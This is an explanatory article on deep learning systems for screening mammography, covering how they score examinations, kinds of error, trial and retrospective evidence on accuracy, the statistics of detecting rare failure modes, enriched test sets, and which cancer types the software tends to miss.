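# When deep learning mammography systems fail, and how to find out before they are used

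## How does a mammography system turn an X-ray into a decision, and what counts as an error?

In screening mammography, health services offer regular breast X-rays to women without symptoms, to find cancers while they are still small. Radiologists read the images, and in recent years they have begun using software based on deep learning to help them. In deep learning, a program adjusts a very large set of internal numbers until its output fits a collection of images with known outcomes, rather than following rules that developers wrote for recognising cancer. Several such systems have regulatory clearance in Europe and the United States, and all of them make mistakes.

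### The screening examination

A radiographer takes two pictures of each breast, one from above (the craniocaudal view) and one at an angle from the side (the mediolateral oblique view), so a standard examination has four images. If they are too unclear to read, the woman comes back for new ones.

In most organised European programmes, two radiologists then read the images independently, which is called double reading, and a consensus meeting or a third reader settles the doubtful cases. In Norway, each radiologist scores the examination from 1 (normal) to 5 (high suspicion of malignancy), and a score of 2 or more from either sends it to a consensus meeting, according to Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026) in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence (AI)*. England also makes two readers mandatory, according to *Breast screening: guidance for image reading*. In Korea's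 national programme, one radiologist reads alone. Stockholm and Copenhagen have moved from double reading to a single radiologist with access to AI, according to Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*.

Recall means calling a woman back for further tests. Under England's *Clinical guidance for breast cancer screening assessment* (2026), she then has more imaging (usually mammography and ultrasound), a clinical examination and, if the findings warrant it, a needle biopsy. Most recalled women do not have cancer. The Norwegian programme recalled 3.3% of women in 2017–2021 and found 6.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or roughly one cancer for every five recalls.

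Everyone else receives a normal result and is invited back after two years in Norway or three in England. Some of these women are diagnosed with breast cancer before then, usually because they have noticed a symptom. These are called interval cancers. There are about 1.8 per 1,000 examinations in Norway and about 3 per 1,000 women in England, where the interval is longer.

### From pixels to a flag

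We use Transpara, made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, as the example because several studies describe its scoring. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) describe how version 1.5 works. The software first evens out differences in intensity between images from different manufacturers' machines. Two modules built on convolutional neural networks then search for calcifications (specks of calcium, some of which accompany cancer) and for soft tissue lesions such as masses.

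A convolutional network slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the image. Each filter gives a high value wherever the pixels beneath it resemble a certain pattern, such as an edge or a bright dot. Further layers apply filters to these values and respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces a number for how strongly a region resembles the cancers in the training images. Training sets the numbers in the filters automatically.

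Transpara combines the calcification and soft tissue findings into regions and gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to 100. By default, it marks regions that score above 60 on the image, but the clinic can change that threshold. It also scores the whole examination from 1 to 10. Alström and colleagues explain that version 2.1 takes the highest region score from all the views and converts it to an examination score using a proprietary look-up table. Additional regions with lower scores therefore do not raise the examination score. According to *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Support System on Screening Mammography Cases*, version 1.7.1 did not take into account a woman's earlier mammograms, which radiologists often compare with the current ones.

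ScreenPoint calibrates the ten-point scale so that about a tenth of screening examinations receive each score. A score of 10 means that an examination is among the most suspicious tenth, not that it has a particular probability of cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2.1 on 117,709 Norwegian examinations. About 6% of the examinations that scored 10 belonged to women with a cancer found at that screening or within the next two years.

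The last step is to apply a threshold, the score above which an examination is flagged. The whole-number scores come from a continuous score, for which Lång and colleagues give three possible cut-offs: 9.01 flags about 10% of women, 9.67 about 4% and 9.92 about 1%. Somebody has to decide how many healthy women may be flagged for each additional cancer, because the image alone can't determine which cut-off is right.

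Two women from the same Swedish study illustrate the scheme. The first was 57 and had once had breast reduction surgery. Two radiologists had read her mammograms as normal at two successive screenings, although a mass with blurred margins had grown between the screenings. The software scored that region 81 and the whole examination 10. Fourteen months later she had a 12-centimetre tumour that had spread. The second woman was 56, and her examination scored 8.5, which rounds up to 9 and is below all three cut-offs. Sixteen months later, doctors found a 27-millimetre cancer in a place the software had not marked. Reviewers who went back to her screening images could not see the cancer there either.

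### Four kinds of error

In their review *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of error. A false negative, or miss, is an examination with cancer that the system does not flag. A false positive is a flagged examination without cancer. A location error occurs when the system flags an examination with cancer but marks the wrong place, perhaps elsewhere in the same breast. A technical error is a failure to process the images or produce any result.

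Studies seldom count location errors or processing failures. Zeng and colleagues found seven studies covering 447,676 examinations, of which one reported on location and one on processing failures. A system can have good overall results and still make either kind of error.

A system can flag an examination that contains cancer but mark the wrong place, and a count of whole examinations records this as a success. Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024), in *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, had four radiologists compare Transpara's marks with the locations where cancers were later found. For 126 screen-detected cancers that the software had scored 10, the marks were correct in at least one view every time. For 120 interval cancers with the same score, they were correct in 93 cases and wrong in 27. A table of examination scores would count those 27 women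 as correctly flagged, but a radiologist who followed the marks would have examined healthy tissue. The comparison also depends on judgement, because there is no agreed rule for how close a mark must be to the cancer.

Accuracy figures tend to leave out examinations that the software failed to process. Lång and colleagues began with 461 women. Three examinations failed to import, and the software could not process another 27 because they came from incompatible equipment, such as computed radiography, an older technique that records the X-ray on a reusable plate. Their accuracy figures cover only the remaining women. Koch and colleagues had to exclude a woman because the software produced no score for her left breast, which had the cancer. A clinic cannot exclude such a patient, so it needs a rule for these cases. The obvious rule is to have a human read the images.

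### Ten thousand women

The counts that Larsen and colleagues published for version 2.1 make it possible to work through the usual measures. Scaled down to 10,000 women with one examination each, and with a score of 10 as the flag, they look like this:

| | Cancer found at screening or within two years | No cancer found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (score 10) | 66 | 1,005 | 1,071 |
| Not flagged (score 1–9) | 14 | 8,915 | 8,929 |
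| Total | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the system flags, here 83%, or about 66 of 80. Specificity is the share of cancer-free examinations that it does not flag, here 90%, or 8,915 of 9,920. Because so few women have cancer, a specificity of 90% still produces about fifteen false positives for every cancer flagged. These false positives are flags, not recalls; the radiologists who originally read these examinations recalled about 260 cancer-free women per 10,000.

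Lowering the threshold so that scores of 8 and 9 also count as flagged reduces the misses from 14 to 7 but raises the false positives from 1,005 to 3,089. Sensitivity becomes 92% and specificity 69%, with the same software and images. A claim that a system "misses 17% of cancers" therefore means little without the threshold.

The AUC (area under the curve) compares systems without using a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without it. The 80 women with cancer and 9,920 without it in the table form nearly 794,000 such pairs. Larsen and colleagues report an AUC of 0.928, so the scores put about 736,000 pairs in the right order and about 57,000 in the wrong one. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5. The measure is useful for comparing systems, but clinics don't work with pairs of women, and two systems with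 the same AUC can have quite different sensitivities at the threshold a programme uses.

### Who had cancer?

All these figures depend on the reference standard, which is the evidence used to decide whether a woman had cancer. This evidence is usually good for women whom the programme recalls, because a pathologist examines tissue, but a cancer occasionally appears later at a spot that an assessment clinic had examined and cleared. Pathology also confirms some cancers that would never have caused symptoms in the woman's lifetime, and flagging one of these still counts as a correct detection.

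Women who are sent home without a biopsy are recorded as having "no cancer" if nobody diagnoses one before the study's follow-up ends. The length of follow-up varies. In the review by Zeng and colleagues, some studies followed women for two years and one for a single year, while two counted only the cancers found at the screening itself. If a system flags a real cancer that nobody finds within the period, the result is counted as a false positive. To study genuine false positives, Martiniussen and colleagues required two further negative screening rounds, with up to six years of follow-up, but few researchers can wait that long.

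Interval cancers count as cancers at the earlier screening, but many could not be seen on those images. Radiologists who review the old images usually sort these cancers into those that were not visible, those that showed only subtle signs, and those that a reader should have caught. England's guidance on interval cancers, *Breast screening* (2024), gives the shares as about 80%, 13% and 7%. Lång and colleagues found 61%, 26% and 13% for southern Sweden, and Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, found nothing abnormal in 69% of 119 Swiss cases.

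Part of the spread probably comes from the screening interval, since a new tumour has more time to grow in three years than in 18 months or two years. Part of it comes from the reviewers. The two in Sweden knew that every woman whose images they reviewed had developed cancer, which, according to the study, inflates the number of apparent misses. English reviewers must first look without the later images, and they may use the most serious category only if they all agree.

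These categories are also hard to apply to software. Among the 93 interval cancers that Transpara marked in the right place, Koch and colleagues classified 37 as true negatives, meaning that a radiologist had no reason to recall the woman. In 24 of the 93, they could see no sign of cancer on the screening images. The network may have detected a pattern too faint for the eye, but most of its marks on such inconspicuous cancers matched the cancer's location in only one of the two views, so the matches could be coincidental.

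The choice of standard affects the results considerably. In the Norwegian data, counting only the cancers that radiologists found at screening raises the sensitivity from 83% to 93.5% and the AUC from 0.928 to 0.976. This narrower standard also prevents a system from outperforming radiologists at finding cancers, because they found every cancer it includes. Including the interval cancers is fairer in that respect, although it counts as errors some misses that no reader of those images could have avoided.

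### What a miss costs

The consequences of a flag or a false negative depend on how a screening programme uses the software. In the studies covered by *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review from January 2026, the software acted as a second independent reader, as a triage tool that determined how many humans read an examination, or as an aid that marked the image while humans made every decision.

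Where the software replaces one of two readers, a radiologist still reads every examination and can send it to a consensus meeting without the software's agreement. A cancer is missed if neither the radiologist nor the software flags it, or if the consensus meeting dismisses it. In the population studied in *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, the second readers were more experienced and detected more cancers than the first, so replacing the second reader removes the stronger of the two.

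When the software is used as decision support, it does not replace any human reader. If it fails to mark a cancer, that does harm only if the missing mark reassures a radiologist who would otherwise have been suspicious. Some programmes add the software to two human readers. In the British GEMINI study, described in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, senior readers reviewed the mammograms of women whom the software had flagged but the radiologists had not recalled. If the software misses a cancer under this arrangement, the woman gets the same result as she would from ordinary double reading. The drawback is false positives, which take up reading time and lead to some unnecessary recalls.

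Triage changes how many radiologists read each examination. In MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,915 women, examinations that Transpara scored from 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and those it scored 10 went to two. The radiologists also saw Transpara's marks. If a woman with cancer had a low score, one radiologist read her examination instead of two.

The most drastic form of triage rules out examinations that the system classifies as normal, so no human reads them. A missed cancer then goes undetected until the woman notices a lump or has her next screening. If the Norwegian programme had ruled out all scores from 1 to 7, its radiologists would not have had to read 68% of the examinations. These included examinations of 77 women with cancer. The radiologists had missed 67 of those cancers at that screening, so ruling out the examinations would have meant also missing the 10 that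 they found. The programme and the women it invites should decide whether missing those 10 cancers in 117,709 examinations is acceptable.

A system can also use two thresholds. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* evaluates a scheme in which the system classes the exams with the lowest scores as normal, uses the highest scores as a safety net for cancers the radiologist misses, and refers the exams in between to the radiologist.

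### The rate and the circumstances

A programme that intends to leave some examinations unread needs to know which cancers the system will miss, as well as how many. The table shows 14 misses but not which cancers they were. Suppose that 20 of the 80 cancers grow without forming a clear mass. One system might miss 4 of these 20 and 10 of the other 60. Another might miss 12 of the 20 and only 2 of the other 60. Both miss 14 cancers and so have the same sensitivity, but the second finds only 40% of the cancers that don't form a clear mass. The second system has a failure mode, which is a describable set of circumstances in which a system errs more often than it does on average.

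Two versions of a system can flag almost the same number of cancers but in different women. Larsen and colleagues compared two versions of Transpara on 200 interval cancers. Version 1.7 gave 90 of them a score of 10, and version 2.1 gave 89 that score, but only 66 women were in both groups. The newer version flagged 23 cancers that the older one had scored lower, and missed 24 that the older one had flagged.

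## How often do these systems err, and why does an average not say where?

The strongest evidence on average performance comes from MASAI, the Swedish trial in which Transpara's score determined whether one or two radiologists read an examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in the *Lancet* in January, reports its main result. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to reading with the software or to ordinary double reading. The researchers then counted interval cancers.

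There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the software group and 1.76 in the double-reading group, or roughly 82 women against 93. The ratio of the rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fit the data reasonably well) from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial protocol allowed the software to raise the rate by up to 20%, and the upper end of the interval, an 18% rise, is just within that limit. The result rules out a large increase in interval cancers but does not establish a decrease.

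Sensitivity was 80.5% with the software and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain held across age groups and levels of breast density, and for invasive cancers, but not for in situ cancers, which have not yet grown into the surrounding tissue. These are good results, but they still leave about one cancer in five undetected at screening.

### Radiologists who could choose

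The German PRAIM study is larger but harder to interpret. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, with 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. The software, Vara MG, used one threshold to tag 57% of the examinations as normal and another, the safety net, to alert radiologists who had dismissed one of the most suspicious 1.5%. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 and 38.3 women per 1,000, respectively.

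The groups were not randomised. Radiologists chose whether to use the software's viewer for each examination, and they could see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some used the software's viewer for normal-tagged examinations and their usual viewer for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers corrected for this by giving the most weight to examinations that had a similar chance of being in either group. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 per 1,000 in the software group and 6.0 in the comparison group, so about half of the reported advantage depends on the statistical model.

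They tested the model on a made-up intervention that could not have had an effect, and the estimated effect was close to zero (0.8%, interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out every difference between radiologists who like the software and those who don't. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a September 2026 review by Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, rates the certainty of the evidence from PRAIM and similar non-randomised studies as very low, and that from MASAI as moderate.

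Both studies measure radiologists working with a system, so a cancer that the software scores low counts as detected if a radiologist finds it, and a cancer that the software flags counts as missed if the radiologist dismisses the flag. In PRAIM, radiologists using the software found 20 cancers among examinations that it had tagged as normal, and the results count these software errors as detected cancers. The number of cancers tagged as normal must be higher than 20, because the study did not yet include interval cancers. The radiologists also rejected 1,156 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts that they saw, and only longer follow-up can reveal how many of those women had cancer.

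### The software alone

To measure the software's own errors, researchers run it on stored examinations whose outcomes they already know. The largest such study is by Hovda, Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations*. They ran a later version of Vara on Norwegian examinations that included 5,977 screen-detected and 1,812 interval cancers, and counted the cancers among the examinations with the lowest scores:

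| Share of examinations classed as normal | Screen-detected cancers among them | Interval cancers among them | Share of all cancers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21 | 342 | 4.7% |
| 70% | 107 | 625 | 9.4% |
| 80% | 200 | 838 | 13.3% |
| 90% | 423 | 1,116 | 19.8% |

Radiologists had recalled 3.2% of these women and found 76.7% of the cancers. When the software flagged the most suspicious 3%, it caught 67.0%. *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms* (Larsen, Aglen and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with Transpara 1.7. At the radiologists' recall rate, the software would have selected 63% of the cancers, compared with the 79% that double reading found. The method favours the radiologists somewhat, because a cancer that only the software flagged counts only if it was found within two years.

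Google's system found more of the cancers than the first human reader did in a British study of 115,973 women. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, report a sensitivity of 54.1% for the software and 43.7% for the reader, with specificities of 94.3% and 95.2%. Both sensitivities look low because the researchers counted every cancer diagnosed over 39 months, including those found at the next screening. When they counted only the cancers found at the original screening, the software's sensitivity was 91.3%.

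Ciurescu and colleagues combined results of this kind from nine studies with 5,550 cancers and found an average sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%, but the studies had set their thresholds in different ways. Three matched a human reader's specificity, four used the vendor's or the model's own threshold, and two picked the threshold that worked best on the test images, which makes the software look more accurate than it is. The average AUC across 14 studies was 0.890. The 95% prediction interval, which estimates where the result of one further study would fall, runs from 0.731 to 0.960, so a clinic can't tell from the average alone whether to expect a mediocre system or an excellent one.

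Within a single programme, different systems can have similar AUCs. Larsen and colleagues list values of 0.921 to 0.928 for four systems on Norwegian data. Even there, an average applies only to one version of one product. The share of screen-detected cancers with Transpara's top score rose from 87.1% in version 1.7 to 93.5% in version 2.1.

### What the reviews of errors have counted

The review by Zeng and colleagues covers errors rather than accuracy. Its search ended in July 2022, and five of its seven studies tested versions of Transpara, so its findings mostly describe one product up to that date. When the studies are pooled by cut-off, higher cut-offs produce fewer false positives but more misses. Flagging every score above 3 produces about 7,180 false positives and 2 misses per 10,000 examinations. Cut-offs of 5 and 7 reduce the false positives to about 4,690 and 2,990. A cut-off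 of 9 gives about 1,080 false positives and 12 misses, though the interval for the misses runs from 6 to 26.

Zeng and colleagues report misses as 0.12% of all examinations, or 12 per 10,000. That share looks small because fewer than one examination in a hundred contains a cancer. In the screening populations they cover, those 12 misses would be 12% to 19% of the cancers.

Error rates also vary between studies that used the same cut-off. Studies that included interval cancers reported more misses and fewer false positives. Later versions seemed to miss fewer cancers and produce more false positives than an early version, but the comparison is between different studies in different countries.

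Very few studies up to 2022 reported on other kinds of error. The one study of location counted stray marks made by a prototype in 245 examinations, only 3 of them with cancer. It could not measure how often software flags a woman with cancer but marks the wrong place. The one study that mentioned processing failures reported none in 114,421 examinations.

In a more recent study, Kelly and colleagues found that Google's system flagged a quarter of the women who later had an interval cancer. It marked the correct breast in 88% of those cases, but the lesion itself in only 58%. Another recent study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026), started with 50,000 women and had to exclude 4,354 (8.7%) because the software was not meant for their examinations. These women had breast implants, more or fewer than four images,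 or images that a radiographer had to retake.

The later review by Ciurescu and colleagues pools accuracy and programme outcomes but not types of error. In that review, only 7 of 26 studies reported performance separately by breast density, although density is the best-known reason mammography fails.

### Seven cancers in 100,000 examinations

Even the largest studies could have missed a serious weakness in these systems, and simple arithmetic shows why.

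Suppose 1% of women have a condition that might confuse the software, such as an unusual scar, and that they develop cancer as often as everyone else. Suppose also that screening and follow-up together find 7 cancers per 1,000 examinations. A study of 100,000 examinations would then include 700 cancers, about 7 of them in women with the condition.

Even if the software flags all seven, that result rules out only miss rates above about 35%, by the usual 95% standard. A system that misses 35% of such cancers has a 65% chance of flagging each one, so it would flag all seven about one time in twenty (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.049).

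Measuring the sensitivity properly takes many more cases. The standard formula for the number of cancers needed is 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*², where *p* is the expected sensitivity and *d* is the margin of error. For a sensitivity of 85% and a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 49 cancers with the condition, or 700,000 examinations at a rate of 7 per 100,000. Halving the margin to 5 points quadruples both numbers, to 196 cancers and 2.8 million examinations.

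| Share of women with the condition | Their cancers in 100,000 examinations | Miss rate still possible if the software flags them all | Examinations needed for a margin of 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70 | 4% | 70,000 |
| 1% | 7 | 35% | 700,000 |
| 0.1% | usually none or one | 95% (with one cancer) | 7 million |

The Norwegian study of a million examinations included 7,789 cancers. About 78 of these would be in women with a condition that affects 1% of women, which is enough to measure sensitivity in that group to within about 8 percentage points. For a condition that affects one woman per thousand, the study would have only about 8 cancers. The software group in MASAI had roughly 420 cancers in all, so about 4 would be in women with a condition that affects 1%.

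Some published subgroup results rest on very few cancers. Kelly and colleagues included 1,132 women of mixed ethnicity, who would have had about 20 cancers at the study's average rate. The software's sensitivity in this group was 4.8 percentage points below the first reader's, with an interval from 16 points below to no difference. Warren and colleagues divided their sample into 29 subgroups, 25 of which had fewer than 300 cancers. Women imaged on Siemens machines had only 35, and replacing the second reader with software lowered sensitivity in this subgroup by 5.7 points, with an interval from a 14.3-point drop to no change. Both teams report no notable differences between subgroups, but with so few cancers they could easily have missed a difference of several points.

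Testing many subgroups also produces false leads. If 29 groups have no real differences and researchers test each at the usual 5% level, they can expect one or two to look significant by chance. Stricter tests would remove most of these, but researchers would then need even more cancer cases to detect the real failures.

A serious weakness in a small group barely changes a system's overall sensitivity. If a system finds only 40% of cancers in a group with 1% of the cancers, and 85% in everyone else, its overall sensitivity is 84.55%. MASAI's confidence interval for sensitivity is nearly 8 points wide, so the trial could not detect a loss of half a point. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results*, a study of 306,839 British mammograms, argues for detailed subgroup analysis because an overall improvement can hide harm to particular women, and prospective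 studies are usually too small to reveal it.

False positives are much easier to study than missed cancers, because nearly every woman screened is cancer-free. If a condition affects 1% of women, 100,000 examinations will include about 993 women who have the condition but not cancer. If the software flags 10% of them, the study can estimate that rate to within about 2 percentage points. Researchers can therefore measure false-positive rates in fairly small groups, even when the same data include too few cancers to estimate the miss rate with any precision.

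### Ten yes-or-no factors

A system might also fail only when several characteristics occur together. It could work on dense breasts and on images from a particular machine, but fail on dense breasts imaged with that machine. If two independent characteristics each occur in a tenth of women, both occur in 1% of them, so 100,000 examinations would again include seven cancers in women with both.

As more factors are considered, there are soon too few cancers to cover every combination. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as whether the woman is over 60, whether she has had surgery and whether the tumour shows calcifications, have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations. A study of 100,000 examinations has about 700 cancers, so at least 324 combinations would contain none, even if the cancers were spread as evenly as possible. In practice, the cancers would cluster in the common combinations and leave far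 more than 324 empty. The million Norwegian examinations would supply between seven and eight cancers per combination on average. Counting only yes-or-no factors also understates the number of combinations, since density has four grades and there are many more than two kinds of mammography machine.

If each factor has roughly the same effect whatever the others are, a separate estimate for every combination is unnecessary. A statistical model could then estimate ten effects from 700 cancers and predict sensitivity well, even for combinations absent from the data. But that assumption excludes failures that arise from combinations of factors, and 700 cancers are too few to check it thoroughly. A study of this size cannot show whether any of the 1,024 combinations is dangerous.

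### Adding cancers to the test set

Because cancers are rare in screening, researchers often build enriched test sets, which contain a much higher share of cancers than ordinary screening. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* used 13,896 examinations with 1,254 cancers, or 9%. At 7 cancers per 1,000 examinations, an unselected sample would have needed about 180,000 examinations to include as many cancers. A smaller study, *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, included 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer.

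Enrichment lets researchers estimate sensitivity without collecting and processing huge numbers of normal examinations. It should not change the software's own sensitivity or specificity, because a program with a fixed threshold gives a woman's images the same score regardless of whether other examinations in the set contain cancer.

The share of flags that turn out to be cancer, however, varies widely with how common cancer is in the group. In ordinary Norwegian screening, about 6% of the women with a top Transpara score have cancer. At the same sensitivity and specificity, 45% of the software's flags would be correct in a set where 9% of women have cancer, and 84% would be correct in the set of 220 women. Anyone who expected 45% or 84% in a clinic would greatly underestimate the number of false alarms.

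The selection of cases can distort sensitivity and specificity too. In the Norwegian enriched set, 92.7% of the screen-detected cancers had a score of 10, but only 40.0% of the interval cancers did. The sensitivity for both together was 79.9%, because about three-quarters of the cancers were screen-detected, much as in the national programme. If the set had contained equal numbers of each, the same software would have had a sensitivity of 66%. The choice of healthy women also matters, because a set full of benign lumps will produce more false positives than a set of plainly normal breasts.

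*Challenges in Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Breast Cancer Screening Programs*, a systematic review, lists enriched data and small samples among the main concerns about the evidence, and says false positives are likely to increase in such sets. If the software's threshold is fixed, the increase could only come from which healthy women the set includes, because adding cancers doesn't change a healthy woman's score.

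Unlike software, radiologists may read a test differently from a normal day's work if they know it contains many cancers. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a review in which software clearly beat radiologists on ordinary mammograms in reader studies, with an AUC of 0.87 against their 0.81, but only about matched their original readings in consecutive screening cohorts. Ciurescu and colleagues compared the software's own AUC in samples enriched with cancers (0.891) and in consecutive ones (0.889), and found practically no difference. These findings seem to conflict, but both might be explained if the test setting makes radiologists look worse without making the software look better. The studies also differ in many other ways.

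Enrichment helps much less with rare conditions. A condition present in 1% of women would account for 12 or 13 of the 1,254 cancers in the Norwegian set, far short of 49. To reach 49, researchers would have to deliberately select cancers with that condition from archives that cover about 700,000 examinations. They would also need to know which condition to look for and how to find it in the records. Researchers need other methods to search for unnamed groups in which the system fails.

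## Which cancers do they miss, and which healthy women do they flag?

Several research groups have reviewed a system's errors case by case, comparing the images with pathology reports and patient records. They repeatedly found small tumours and tumours in dense breasts among the missed cancers, and calcifications among the false positives. The studies disagree on other points, often because they tested different products or used different thresholds.

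### The missed invasive cancers

In one of the larger collections of misses, Sung Eun Song and colleagues at Korea University ran Insight MMG, a product of the South Korean company Lunit, on the mammograms of 1,082 consecutive women with invasive breast cancer diagnosed between 2014 and 2020. The software missed 14% of 1,097 cancers, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?* A cancer counted as missed unless the software marked the right place, which is a stricter rule than judging by the score for the whole examination. The study left out in situ cancers. ecancer's *AI effective at detecting advanced breast cancer but misses some cases* cites an earlier estimate of a 19.4% miss rate for all breast cancers together.

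Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports 154 missed cancers. Compared with the cancers the software found, they were more often 2 cm or smaller, low-grade and in younger women, and they had spread to the lymph nodes less often. The miss rate was highest for hormone-receptor-positive cancers, which grow in response to oestrogen or progesterone. It was lowest for HER2-positive cancers, which have large amounts of HER2, a protein that drives cell growth. Song's explanation is that HER2-positive cancers often come with calcifications and that triple-negative cancers, which have neither HER2 nor hormone receptors, tend to be bulkier. Hormone-receptor-positive cancers are often fainter on a mammogram.

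Radiologists judged 95 of the 154 missed cancers (62%) actionable, meaning the images showed enough to justify further tests. Hall (2025), in *New Study Examines Key Factors with False Negatives on AI Mammography Analysis*, lists dense breasts, tumours under 2 cm and positions outside the usual area of breast tissue as the main factors in these cases. AuntMinnie's *Particular breast cancer features contribute to AI mammography misses* adds two subtle signs: architectural distortion, where the tissue is pulled out of its normal pattern without a visible lump, and amorphous calcifications, which are too small or hazy to have a definite shape. Radiologists had also missed about a third of the cancers that the software missed.

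### Small tumours

*An Exploration of Discrepant Recalls Between AI and Human Readers* (van Winkel, Sechopoulos and colleagues, 2025) compared Lunit's software with radiologists on 1,829 European examinations and identified cancers on which they disagreed. The software missed 15 cancers that at least one radiologist flagged, and flagged 11 that at least one radiologist dismissed. The cancers the software missed had a median size of 9 mm, compared with 21 mm for those the radiologists dismissed.

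Fourteen radiologists then described the 26 cancers, but they agreed so poorly with each other that their descriptions of shape and margins are weak evidence. The size difference is more reliable, because one radiologist measured every tumour without knowing which group it belonged to.

In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the software missed eight of 95 cancers. Those eight averaged 10.4 mm, compared with 15.7 mm for all 95. RSNA's *AI Catches One Third of Interval Breast Cancers* (2025) describes a related pattern on tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that reconstructs thin slices of the breast from X-rays taken at several angles. The interval cancers that the software located on earlier images tended to be larger than those it didn't, and were more likely to have reached the lymph nodes.

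These systems can miss larger cancers as well as small ones. In *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence* (2020), Lång, Dustler and colleagues ran Transpara 1.4.0 on the mammograms of 9,581 Swedish women, including 68 with screen-detected cancers. Seven of the cancers scored 5 or lower. Three of these were tubular cancers, which have an excellent prognosis, and measured 7 mm or less. Three others measured 20 mm, and one of those was high-grade.

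Three radiologists reviewed the seven cancers and considered six clearly visible. Six also looked like spiculated masses (lumps with spikes radiating from the edge), and six of the seven women had dense breasts. The researchers could not work out why the software gave these examinations low scores.

We can't tell from six misses whether this version was bad at spiculated masses without also knowing how many it scored high. Three of the seven misses in the same study were tubular cancers and three were ductal, but the study included only 10 tubular cancers compared with 33 ductal ones, so the miss rates were 30% and 9%. Martiniussen and colleagues studied 120 cancers that both Lunit's software and a Norwegian research model had scored high. Spiculated masses were the most common feature, appearing in 35 of the 120.

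The same caution applies to hormone receptors. About 70% of breast cancers are hormone-receptor-positive, according to Song, so they would make up most of the cancers a system missed, and most of those it found, even if it detected every type equally well. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* describes 27 cancers that software located on earlier mammograms after radiologists had missed them, and 23 were oestrogen-receptor-positive. Song and colleagues compared miss rates between types, which is better evidence of a weakness, but only for one product.

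The evidence so far suggests that software does not struggle with lobular cancers, which radiologists often find hard to see. In the Swedish study, 10 of 11 lobular cancers scored above 5. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the software alone found 10 cancers, five of them lobular, and missed 13, one of them purely lobular. Eight of the 13 missed cancers scored 9, just below the top score of 10, and another scored 10 only because of a finding in the other breast.

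### Calcifications

The most detailed breakdown by type of finding is for Lunit's tomosynthesis product. Brown-Mulry, Isaac and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance of a Commercial Digital Breast Tomosynthesis Model*, tested it on 163,449 screening examinations from four hospitals of Emory University in Atlanta. Lunit helped to fund the study and employs some of its authors. The results below are for the company's own threshold and count only cancers that screening found:

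| Group | Cancers | Sensitivity | False positives among cancer-free examinations | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examinations | 1,368 | 73% | 7% | 0.91 |
| Invasive cancer | 914 | 83% | 7% | 0.94 |
| Non-invasive cancer | 454 | 55% | 7% | 0.85 |
| Mass | 236 | 85% | 13% | 0.93 |
| Architectural distortion | 214 | 83% | 19% | 0.90 |
| Asymmetry between the breasts | 538 | 78% | 10% | 0.92 |
| Calcifications | 627 | 66% | 18% | 0.80 |

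The software missed a third of the cancers with calcifications and nearly half of the non-invasive cancers. These may be largely the same weakness, because non-invasive cancers often appear only as calcifications. Brown-Mulry and colleagues suggest that tomosynthesis could be partly responsible, since tiny calcifications may be visible on only a few slices.

The AUCs of 0.80 and 0.85 are not directly comparable. For calcifications, the researchers compared cancers with cancer-free examinations that also had calcifications, many of them suspicious enough for a biopsy. For non-invasive cancers, they used all the cancer-free examinations, most of which are easy to recognise as normal. The harder comparison lowers the AUC but doesn't affect the sensitivity, so the 66% sensitivity is better evidence that the software has trouble with calcifications.

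Other studies seem to contradict this. In the 2020 Swedish study, every cancer that appeared mainly as calcifications scored 6 or higher, and so did all 11 in situ cancers. *Retrospective Review of Missed Cancer Detection and Its Mammography Findings* reports 27 cancers that radiologists had missed and software located, and calcifications were the most common finding among them. Van Winkel and colleagues found calcifications less often in cancers the software missed than in cancers the radiologists missed, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

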